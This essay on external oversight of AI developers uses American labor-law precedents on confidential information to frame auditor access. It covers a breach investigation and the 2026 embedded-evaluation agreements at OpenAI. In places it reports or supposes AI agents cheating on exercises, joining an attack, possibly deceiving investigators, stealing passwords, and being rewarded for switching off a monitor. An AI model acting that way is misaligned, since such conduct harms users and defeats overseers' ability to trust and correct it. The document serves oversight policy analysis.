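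To check whether the final set was nearly complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They traced 93 to the exact action and linked six more to agents in the set. Overseers should be entitled to run this kind of check and to make follow-up requests. If the investigation had ended after the first visit, the researchers would not have known that some of their evidence was fake.

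The outside researchers could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after a breach, but it prevented the most informative experiments. For example, the outside researchers could not rerun the agents on solvable exercises to see whether they still looked for ways to cheat. They could explain how impossible exercises had probably contributed, but couldn't measure by how much.

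The three researchers also had far more material than they could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Because other copies of the same model had joined the attack, the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the agents. A model from another developer would have avoided this conflict of interest, but using one might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

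The researchers accepted some facts on OpenAI's word. For instance, OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign that they weren't. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about the agents' conduct, but it falls well short of AAL-4's requirement to rule out deception by the company.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had over 100. The researchers said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text.

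One footnote is more troubling. In it, the investigators explain that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They were honest to admit this, and the admission is a good argument for making such access an entitlement. Investigators would have less reason to worry about a developer's reaction if it could not refuse them access next time.

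*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* calls this the only external investigation of the breach and notes that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting in California. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its own inquiry. But Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June and of what the company's leaders understood about them.

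## Confidentiality: when a developer may refuse and what it must offer instead

An employer can object that information is confidential even when a union's request for it is clearly relevant. In American labor law, that objection usually leads to a negotiation. The employer must prove that it has a secret worth protecting, then look for another way to give the union what it needs. The leading case arose from ten failed aptitude tests at a power plant.

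### The aptitude test at Detroit Edison

Detroit Edison, an electric utility, used the test to choose "Instrument Man B" workers, who maintained the instruments at its plant in Monroe, Michigan. In 1971, ten employees applied for six openings. None reached the pass mark of 10.3, and the company filled the jobs with people from outside the group the union represented there. The union's contract required promotion by seniority unless the candidates' abilities differed significantly. The union filed a grievance, arguing that the test was unfair and that the company had wrongly passed over senior employees.

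To prepare for arbitration, the union asked for the company's records on the test. Detroit Edison supplied a consultant's report and its studies of how well the test predicted job performance, but refused to hand over the questions, answer sheets or applicants' scores. The company argued that the test would stop working if applicants could prepare for the questions, and that it had promised to keep each person's score confidential.

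During the arbitration, the company provided the scores without names, some sample questions and details of the scoring, and it offered to release the named score of anyone who signed a waiver. At the later Labor Board hearing, it offered to give the questions and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union. The union turned down both offers, saying it should not have to "employ an outsider" for ordinary grievance work.

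The Board ordered the company to give everything directly to the union. The union could not copy the test or show it to anyone who might take it, and had to return it after the arbitration. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the order.

In March 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that decision, splitting five to four on the questions and answer sheets. The company had not properly disputed their relevance before the Board, so the Court considered only whether they should go directly to the union. In the majority opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the Board's restrictions were "only as effective as the sanctions available to enforce them". The union was not a party to the enforcement case, so a court might have been unable to punish it for ignoring the restrictions. No sanction covered accidental leaks, which the Court considered the most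 realistic danger.

The Court ruled six to three that the company had satisfied its duty by offering to release the named scores with the applicants' consent. It refused to adopt a rule that a union's interest in relevant information always comes first. Asking for consent would have been a small burden on the union, since it was pursuing the grievance of those same ten applicants. The company had evidence that coworkers had harassed low scorers after earlier disclosures, and nothing suggested that it had invented the concern to obstruct the union.

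Justice Byron White dissented on both points. He thought the union, which had represented Detroit Edison workers since about 1943, would not risk that relationship by leaking a test. He added that a psychologist's fee might lead a union to give up a useful request, and that the union might miss a pattern of bias if some employees withheld consent. These are real drawbacks, but the substitutes seem to have worked fairly well in this case. The arbitrator did not think the union had suffered from not seeing the test. He upheld the test but found the pass mark too high, and one of the ten applicants got the job after a further evaluation.

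In April 1979, in *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*, the Sixth Circuit refused to enforce the order to give the test directly to the union or to release the scores unconditionally. Neither court ruled that the union had no right to learn about the test.

### Hazardous chemicals and trade secrets

In 1977, unions at plants owned by 3M, Colgate-Palmolive and Borden asked what their members were breathing and handling. The unions at 3M and Colgate requested illness and death statistics, the results of medical studies, the contaminants the companies monitored and the generic name of every substance in the plant. Borden's union requested a list of raw materials. All three employers refused. The manager of Colgate's plant complained of a "fishing expedition", and 3M said that a list of chemicals would not help the union and might reveal trade secrets.

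The Board ordered the companies to provide most of the information. The companies could remove from the medical data anything that might reasonably identify an employee. They could also withhold the few chemical names that were trade secrets, but had to negotiate with the unions over conditions for disclosing them.

The unions objected that the Board should first have decided whether they were entitled to the secret names. In *Oil, Chemical & Atomic Workers Local Union No. 6-418 v. NLRB* (1983), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Board's approach. The companies had broken the law by insisting that the whole request was irrelevant, which left nothing to negotiate about, and not by refusing to reveal the names without conditions. Trade secrets made up only a small part of what the unions wanted, so protecting them could not excuse a complete refusal.

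The court added that if the parties could find conditions that protected the secret and informed the union, a company that still refused would probably violate the law. If no such conditions existed, the Board "might be forced to sanction" (that is, allow) the refusal. The court expressly declined to say how it would weigh the interests in that case.

Cost was a weaker defense. The Board noted that Colgate had never asked the union to narrow its request or share the expense. The court quoted an earlier Board decision under which the parties must bargain over substantial costs. If they can't agree, the union can inspect the underlying records and compile the information itself.

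### Proving the secret and offering a substitute

The Board still follows this approach. On July 23, 2026, it decided a dispute over a consultant's report on how a Harvard police detective and her supervisors had handled a sexual assault investigation. The police union wanted the report partly to support the detective's complaint of sex discrimination. The union offered to let Harvard remove the students' identities and to restrict who could read the rest. A Harvard official replied that the report was a confidential internal document, and Harvard never responded to the proposed restrictions.

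At the hearing, the official admitted that he had never read the report, and Harvard didn't show it to the judge, even in private. The NLRB's *President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2026) adopted the judge's conclusion that this was a "naked confidentiality claim" and ordered Harvard to supply the report, but allowed it to remove the students' identities.

Under the rules that the judge applied, an employer that withholds relevant information has to do three things:

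1. Prove that it has a legitimate and substantial interest in keeping the information confidential.
2. Show that this interest outweighs the union's need.
3. Seek an accommodation even if it succeeds on the first two points.

An accommodation is another form of disclosure that protects the secret. If the employer proves a confidentiality interest but fails to negotiate an accommodation, the Board usually orders it to negotiate one. If the employer doesn't prove that interest, the Board orders it to produce the information.

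The NLRB's *NP Palace LLC d/b/a Palace Station Hotel & Casino* (2019) confirmed that an employer ordinarily loses its confidentiality defense unless it offers to negotiate an accommodation when the union requests the information. The decision created an exception for an employer that is challenging in court the union's right to represent its workers, because bargaining would forfeit that challenge. AI law may need a similar exception. A developer that disputes a regulator's authority over it in good faith should be able to litigate that question without losing its right to negotiate over secrecy later.

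The employer's proof must be specific. In the Second Circuit's *NLRB v. John Gore Theatrical Grp* (2024), a theater company had refused to give the actors' union some information about its dealings with another company. It argued in court that the information was "proprietary" but did not explain why. The court enforced the Board's order to disclose it. The court also warned that if a private secrecy agreement were enough, an employer could defeat the union's right by signing such agreements for all its business. The ruling was a summary order, which does not set a precedent. Likewise, an AI developer would need a better reason to refuse than a secrecy contract with a data supplier.

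A federal court has applied a similar standard of proof to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which sued to block a California law requiring public summaries of training data. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that its methods for cleaning them were distinctive. In March 2026 the judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later.

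xAI was resisting publication, which destroys a secret. A developer asked to show the same material to one auditor under a duty of secrecy has less to lose, so it should have to prove at least as much. Someone who has examined the data should identify the secret parts and explain how a competitor could use them. A lawyer's letter calling the entire dataset proprietary would resemble Harvard's refusal.

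A few documents may be exempt regardless of how much the overseer needs them. The NLRB (2026) declined in June to reconsider a ruling that notes from collective bargaining are generally privileged, although one member dissented. By analogy, a developer's notes on how to negotiate with its auditor might deserve the same protection, but its notes on a dangerous test result would not.

The forfeiture rule should not apply to AI unchanged. A developer that fails to offer an accommodation in time can fairly lose protection for its own trade secrets. But customers shouldn't lose their privacy because the developer was late, and nobody should receive instructions for a weapon because of the delay. In the Harvard case, the union itself had offered to protect the students. An AI law should protect outsiders even when the developer has lost its own defense.

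### Four interests behind the word "confidential"

An AI developer that calls something confidential may be protecting its business, its customers, the model or the public. One document can involve several of these interests. For example, a transcript of a model writing attack code for a customer might reveal the customer's identity, a working attack and some of the developer's methods, but would not contain the model's weights. Developers should therefore have to say which interest they are relying on and which part of the document it covers.

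A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. AI companies rely heavily on trade secret law. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes this to competition for engineers and the relative lack of other intellectual property protection for AI. In its California lawsuit, xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

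Disclosing a trade secret mainly threatens the developer's profits. That is a good reason not to publish it or show it to a competitor, but a much weaker reason to hide it from an overseer bound to secrecy. Non-disclosure terms and an auditor without close ties to the developer's rivals usually give enough protection. The case for secrecy also weakens as competitors discover the same methods.

The privacy interest belongs to the customers, employees and other people whose information the developer holds. It is strong when a record identifies someone and weak when it only gives totals. Consent can weaken the interest, but a general warning may not remove it. In one First Circuit case, a union requested the named aptitude scores of 22 postal workers. The workers had been told in writing that others might see their results in certain situations, but the court held that they still had some expectation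 of privacy, according to Hinshaw's *Employer Need Not Disclose Result of Psychological Aptitude Tests to Union*. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's terms of service would not justify giving an auditor every conversation with names attached.

The developer can usually protect privacy by removing identifying details, but deleting names is often not enough. A conversation about a rare disease in a small town may still identify the patient.

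Theft of the weights threatens both the developer and anyone the thief could harm with the model, which is a very strong reason not to let a copy leave the developer's systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes weights and training code as increasingly at risk of theft. Insiders are a threat too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that they can eventually bypass some ordinary security measures, and favors keeping weights encrypted even while the model runs. Auditors, like the developer's own staff, should therefore work through controlled access to the model.

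Some information is dangerous to the public whoever holds it. An example is a transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more infectious. The danger is a strong reason not to publish the transcript, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an overseer whose job is to assess that danger, because the developer has no more right to hold it than a qualified government scientist has. An overseer without secure facilities or relevant training has a weaker claim to it. The best protection is to limit the number of readers and copies, and to report how well the model did without repeating its instructions.

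### What each accommodation costs the audit

*Reading on site.* The auditor reads the documents at the developer's offices, or in a closed digital workspace, and takes no copies. This protects trade secrets and dangerous information well. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies considering a merger already use such "clean rooms". But the auditor loses time, the developer may be able to see which files interest the auditor, and the auditor often can't use its own tools. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach, for example, used OpenAI's own model to read the transcripts. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* lists limits on how long and how fast auditors can retrieve sensitive material. These limits make theft slower but also delay an auditor who finds something unexpected.

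A neutral expert whom both sides trust can read the secret and answer the overseer's questions about it, as the psychologist would have done at Detroit Edison. This is most useful when the overseer lacks the skill or security to handle the material. Hiring the expert costs money, and the overseer can't notice anything it didn't ask the expert about. Few experts understand the most advanced AI models and have no ties to any developer. An auditor that already has suitable experts should not have to hire another one.

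A developer that won't hand over its model can instead run the auditor's tests on its own servers. The auditor sends its questions and receives the answers, and the weights stay with the developer. But the auditor has to trust that the answers came from the right model. It also reveals its questions, and it worries that the developer could train its next model on them. Detroit Edison had the same worry about applicants preparing for a test they had seen.

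*Secure computing environments.* A secure enclave can address both problems because it keeps data encrypted in memory. The auditor's questions and the developer's model enter the enclave separately. The enclave then produces a certificate showing which program is running, so each side can check that the program does only what they agreed to. It releases only the agreed results. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that regulators could then trust a measurement without trusting the developer to report it honestly.

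*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how Anthropic and the UK institute tried this with a biology test. The test took less than two hours once everything was set up, but both the model (GPT-2) and the questions were already public. In the pilot in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), researchers went further and ran private safety prompts on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without showing the prompts to Google or the weights to the evaluators.

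The method adds little computing time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. But the survey also notes that designers achieved this speed partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. The Gemini pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so Google controlled the hardware even though it was not supposed to see the prompts. An evaluator that seriously distrusts the developer should ask for hardware housed outside the developer's premises.

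Enclaves also make an audit less flexible. In the biology trial, Anthropic approved the evaluation code and could read it, but could not read the questions. An auditor who needs approval for each new program can't easily follow an unexpected lead. Enclaves therefore suit a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation.

*Samples and summaries.* These expose less, but they can miss the important item. If one training task in 10,000 taught a dangerous habit, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 tasks would contain none of the harmful ones is

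(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

An audit with a 10% chance of finding the problem is weak. It is better to let the auditor search the whole collection by computer and read only the matches. Another problem with summaries is that their author decides what matters. Shortly before the hearing, Harvard reportedly offered to settle the case by giving its police union only the recommendations section of the report, and the judge observed that the union had no reasonable way to know what it would be missing.

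Under *non-disclosure terms*, the auditor sees the information but promises not to reveal it. This hardly limits the investigation, though the public may see a conclusion without the evidence for it. The terms should at least let the auditor report a serious danger to a regulator, which may have its own legal duty of secrecy. They also need an enforceable penalty. In *Detroit Edison*, the Supreme Court distrusted the Board's restrictions because it doubted that a court could punish the union for breaking them. Even a large penalty doesn't prevent an accidental leak, so a promise of secrecy is not enough to protect the model's weights.

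A developer might ask that people who see its training methods not advise a competitor for a year. This request is understandable because misuse is hard to prove afterwards. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed xAI's claims because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used secrets from xAI's former employees.

Broad limits could do serious damage, though. An evaluation organization that could work for only one developer could not compare companies and would depend on that developer for income. The limit should apply only to the individuals who saw the secret, and should bar them from advising competitors but not from auditing other developers. Mergers again provide a model in "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Limits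 on individuals' later employment may be hard to enforce in California, which voids most noncompete agreements.

### A request for training data

Suppose a statutory auditor tests a coding agent and finds that it sometimes steals another user's password when it lacks permission to open a file. The auditor suspects that training rewarded this behavior, so it asks for all 40,000 tasks from the last stage of training, along with the model's attempts, their scores and the programs that calculated the scores. The developer replies that its training data is proprietary.

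The test result clearly makes the request relevant. The developer's reply isn't yet a defense because it doesn't identify a secret. After the auditor objects, the developer has an engineer examine the data and sign a statement that sorts the material into groups. The developer must still show that its interests outweigh the auditor's need for the tasks, attempts and scores.

The parties could then reach the following accommodation:

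| Material | Interest the developer can prove | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tasks based on public software | The overall selection is a trade secret, but few individual tasks are | The auditor searches all of them on site and copies the relevant ones under non-disclosure terms |
| 5,000 tasks from a supplier with a secrecy contract | None from the contract alone | The same |
| 14,000 tasks based on customers' conversations | Customers' privacy | The developer removes identifying details, and the auditor checks some of the removals on site |
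| 1,000 security exercises with working attack code | Risk of harm to the public | Two qualified auditors read the relevant ones on site and make no copies |
| Scoring programs | Trade secret | The auditor runs them on its own examples and reads the parts that scored the suspicious attempts |

The request doesn't include the weights, so the risk of model theft is not a reason to refuse any of it.

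If the search finds 60 tasks in which the model used a stolen password and received full marks, the auditor can report that training rewarded the behavior, and how often, without publishing the tasks. It can't yet say that those tasks caused the behavior in the finished model. To test that, it could ask the developer to repeat the last stage of training without those tasks and see whether the model still steals passwords. That experiment might be expensive, so the parties may have to negotiate over its size and who pays, as the unions and chemical companies had to negotiate over the cost of compiling records.

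If the developer instead ignored the auditor for six months, it would probably lose the protection of its trade secrets under the labor rule, and the auditor could demand copies of the first two groups and the scoring programs. The protections for customers and the attack code should remain.

### When the secret is also the danger

This example is arguably too convenient, because the auditor could separate the stolen passwords from the developer's valuable methods. In a harder case, the developer's most valuable secret is a way of rewarding persistence that also teaches the agent to break into other computers. Removing that secret from the record would also remove the explanation the auditor needs.

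The chemical companies' case raised the same problem. A union that wants to know whether a substance causes cancer needs its name, and the name may be the trade secret. Similarly, any bias in Detroit Edison's test might have been in the exact wording of its questions. The company proposed that someone who would keep the questions secret should read them all, unredacted.

The objection is right about redactions and summaries, which work by separating one fact from another, but it is less convincing against accommodations that control who learns the fact and what they can do with it. For example, an auditor bound by secrecy can read the full reward method on site, even if nobody can make a useful redacted version.

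American workplace safety rules later adopted this kind of solution for chemicals. Under the federal Hazard Communication Standard, a manufacturer can keep a chemical's identity off its safety documents as a trade secret. But the manufacturer must reveal the identity immediately to a doctor or nurse who needs it in an emergency. Outside emergencies, health professionals, employees and their representatives can obtain it by explaining in writing why they need it and agreeing to keep it confidential.

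It is harder to decide what the auditor can say afterwards. Publishing the finding that "the method that rewards persistence also teaches the agent to break into computers" might give a competitor a useful clue. The auditor could publish only the conclusion that a training method creates a serious risk of intrusion, and give the explanation to a regulator. The public would have less evidence, but the regulator could act. If even the short conclusion would reveal a trade secret, the auditor should still publish it, because the developer can survive losing some of its lead more easily than the public can protect itself from a danger it doesn't know about.

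Sharing dangerous information with more people can increase the harm the audit is meant to prevent. If a model has produced a new method for making a biological weapon, a private auditor may not be a suitable reader. The developer could instead show the result to a government laboratory with the right security, and the laboratory could tell the auditor whether the method would work. The auditor would then depend on the laboratory's judgment, which is still better than depending on the developer's.

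In some cases, no suitable reader may exist. The D.C. Circuit left that possibility open, so labor law offers no firm answer. A refusal might then be justified, but it would not be evidence that the model is safe. The auditor should report that it could not check the claim, and a regulator deciding whether to allow the model's release should treat the claim as unproven.

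## Access by agreement and control over what evaluators publish

Where the law gives an overseer no right of access, the developer decides whom to admit. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined in early September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for voluntary testing. On September 9, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

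Within days, the heads of several leading developers promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. By mid-November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators. The agreements let the evaluators see less, and publish less of the evidence, than the company heads had promised.

### What the chief executives promised

Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as an employee. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman made his September 12 pledge in response to Anthropic's. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding outsiders. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) connects the timing to the Hugging Face breach, whose details had alarmed AI researchers and the public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment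 as employee-like access to the companies' training, evaluation and deployment of models.

Giving evaluators the same rights as employees is a vague standard, because employees have different levels of access. An engineer who studies dangerous behavior can open training logs that a salesperson can't. Most employees can at least read internal messages and ask a colleague a question without getting approval first. But they generally can't publish what they learn, so an evaluator with exactly the same rights generally couldn't either.

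Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". On September 22, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

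A delay of that kind is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A delay is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because attackers can't exploit that.

### Five conditions and a standard

On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluation. The signatories asked all frontier developers to meet at least five conditions:

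1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. They should also disclose conflicts of interest and reduce them.
2. Each developer should embed several organizations with different expertise. The evaluators should be free to explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and to speak promptly and without a filter to the company's board. The developer should have only a limited time to make redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
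4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and a source of money that will continue after bad news.
5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The fifth condition makes "employee-like access" much less vague by specifying which employees are meant. Evaluators would get access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior staff who do similar risk assessments. They would also have candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

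The third condition resembles the rule in American labor law that an employer must identify a specific interest before withholding information as confidential. The National Labor Relations Board judges those claims, but the signatories did not propose anyone to judge whether a redaction protects such an interest.

The letter does not oblige developers to give evaluators anything. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Several others run evaluation organizations and would benefit if developers accepted the conditions, which is a reason to read the letter partly as an opening offer, though it doesn't make the conditions unreasonable.

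The signatories wanted conditions like these standardized, codified and enforced. Their example was the forum's AEF-1 standard, which puts minimum operating conditions into terms an evaluator can apply to a particular evaluation. The letter cites early use by METR, the research nonprofit Transluce, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. An evaluator can also use AEF-1 to report the conditions it worked under, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI. Such reports can be useful even when the conditions are poor, because they let readers compare evaluations.

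### OpenAI's terms for Transluce

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on November 13, explains in detail an agreement for Transluce to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended. Transluce wants to know how well these tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly).

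The work takes place at OpenAI's offices over six weeks, starting in early December. That is about 30 working days before subtracting holidays, more than the 20 in the European code of practice, but the period includes Christmas.

Transluce's team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought. It can also review selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It can run some of its own tests and tools on the available models. But the team sees only selected internal tests, and the investigators of the Hugging Face breach found that a sample chosen by the developer can leave out the most important part of what happened.

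If the team needs additional material, it can ask OpenAI, which decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. In Hohfeld's terms, Transluce has no claim to the additional material. It has only kept its freedom to tell people that OpenAI refused, which may embarrass OpenAI into agreeing but doesn't oblige it to.

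Each member of the team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are ordinary for people who will read secret documents. But a union has more freedom to choose its representatives, because American labor law lets each side pick its own except in unusual cases. A developer that can veto individuals could exclude an especially persistent investigator and cite security as the reason.

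Transluce and its staff take no payment. OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and a temporary workspace.

Disputes over access, redactions or other conditions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, which is better than having to rely on the executives because the committee is independent of them. But the committee is still part of the organization that Transluce is assessing, whereas a union that can't get information from an employer can complain to a federal agency.

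Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

This covers far more than the five interests in the open letter. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, because evaluators are embedded to get access to non-public information. An employer that withheld a report from a union merely because it was internal would probably lose, as Harvard did.

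Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on such a model. If Transluce found similar behavior in another internal-only model this winter, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. The board committee does receive the full, unredacted findings.

Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance signed the open letter in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce accepted terms that fall well short of the letter's conditions on access and redaction. It acknowledged that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The most likely explanation is that an evaluator has little bargaining power when the only alternative to a limited agreement is no agreement.

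### Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire

Apollo Research's pilot, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, is the longest of those whose length is public. In the first stage, according to OpenAI's description quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo gets selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results. It also gets records of changes OpenAI made to the training, its monitoring systems and the behavior they flagged, and can talk to researchers who can explain the material.

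Apollo will publish one report on what training rewards, and a second on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. That limit is worth having, though it may be hard to enforce. An unfavorable finding about an unreleased model is usually also confidential, so OpenAI could nearly always give a permitted reason for removing it.

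Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on stress-testing training that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming. That experience should help Apollo find things quickly, but it may also lead Apollo to judge methods it has already helped improve.

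In its first assessment, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample the relevant checkpoints and read transcripts and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, and can follow up on what it finds. This is probably the most valuable freedom in any of the four pilots, because METR can change its plans after a surprising early result. A further assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had only preliminary agreement in November.

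Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will analyze model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer suggests some independence, but helping a company improve its training is different from auditing it, so this arrangement is better counted as a useful engineering project than as a fourth outside assessment.

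### What employees say and what evaluators can repeat

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has different rules for conversations and documents. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless Apollo establishes it independently or OpenAI attests that it is true.

Suppose an OpenAI researcher mentions to Apollo that one training task gave full marks to agents that had switched off a monitor. Apollo can look for the task in the training records and publish what it finds. If it can't tell from the records it can see whether the researcher was right, it can ask OpenAI to attest to the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat the researcher's statement.

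The rule has a reasonable purpose. The researcher may have misremembered or may have been describing an experiment that OpenAI abandoned. A company statement is also better evidence than a remark over lunch, since the company can check its records first and risks its reputation if the statement proves false.

But the rule lets OpenAI veto testimony that nobody can confirm from documents, and some of the most important facts can only be learned from such testimony. For example, often only the people in the room know whether a manager understood an alarm. OpenAI also has more reason to attest to facts that make it look good, so a report built on attestations will tend to be too favorable. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal corrects for some of this, but how much depends on how precisely Apollo can describe what OpenAI refused to confirm. Readers would learn very little from "OpenAI declined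 to attest to one claim about training."

According to NPR, OpenAI also approves in advance which employees the evaluators can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

That doesn't help an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing, and this is the employee an evaluator most needs to meet. The German Works Constitution Act handles this better because it protects employees who help the works council.

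### The right to know and the right to tell

An evaluator can have a right to see information without a right to disclose it. In Hohfeld's scheme, the right to see it is a claim and the right to disclose it is a privilege, which people usually have until they give it up by contract.

Evaluators with more access often have less freedom to publish, because the developer shares confidential information on the condition that they don't disclose it. Transluce can study an internal-only model and read its raw reasoning, but can't publish the results. A university researcher who tests a public chatbot sees only the outputs but can publish everything.

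How much that silence matters depends on who hears the findings. The developer always does, and only the developer can fix the model directly. Goodfire's work is mostly for developers, and a lot of useful safety work needs no other audience. But a developer that learns of a problem that is expensive to fix can also decide to leave it unfixed.

A board can overrule managers, so sending it an uncensored report is a safeguard against executives who want to ignore a finding. The safeguard fails if the board shares their interest in releasing the model on time, or lacks the technical knowledge to see why the finding matters.

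A regulator is in some ways a better audience than either, since it can keep information confidential and has powers that don't depend on the company's goodwill. Transluce's account of its terms doesn't mention a regulator among the recipients. A secrecy agreement doesn't ordinarily override a valid legal demand for a document, but the regulator has to know there is something to demand. The contract should therefore let the evaluator report serious dangers to regulators.

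Members of the public can choose other products, press legislators to act and check whether experts agree with the evaluator, though they can't inspect the company or order it to do anything. Checking requires evidence as well as conclusions, and METR's October assessment of Anthropic gave readers very little evidence.

### The negotiations over publication

On October 13, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working inside one company would take its methods to a rival.

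One of these people said the parties had discussed two ways to prevent leaks. The developer's employees might watch the embedded teams work, and an evaluator might have to stay away from the other companies while embedded at one.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, since a few people moving between Anthropic and OpenAI could carry valuable ideas without copying a file. Limiting each person to one company at a time is a modest response. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols, presumably for the same reason.

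Constant observation would do more harm, because employees would speak less freely with a colleague listening. An electronic record of which documents the team opened could deter theft almost as well, especially if the company could read it only after the report was finished.

A third person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk can be the same information a developer regards as crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

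Reuters also wrote that the discussions had changed quickly. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters article, says the negotiations involved editorial restrictions until October. It adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information.

OpenAI's November agreements fit this anonymous account of the negotiation fairly well, since they left evaluators in control of their conclusions while OpenAI kept considerable control over the evidence. The account still deserves some caution, because each side in a negotiation has reasons to describe the other's demands in the worst light.

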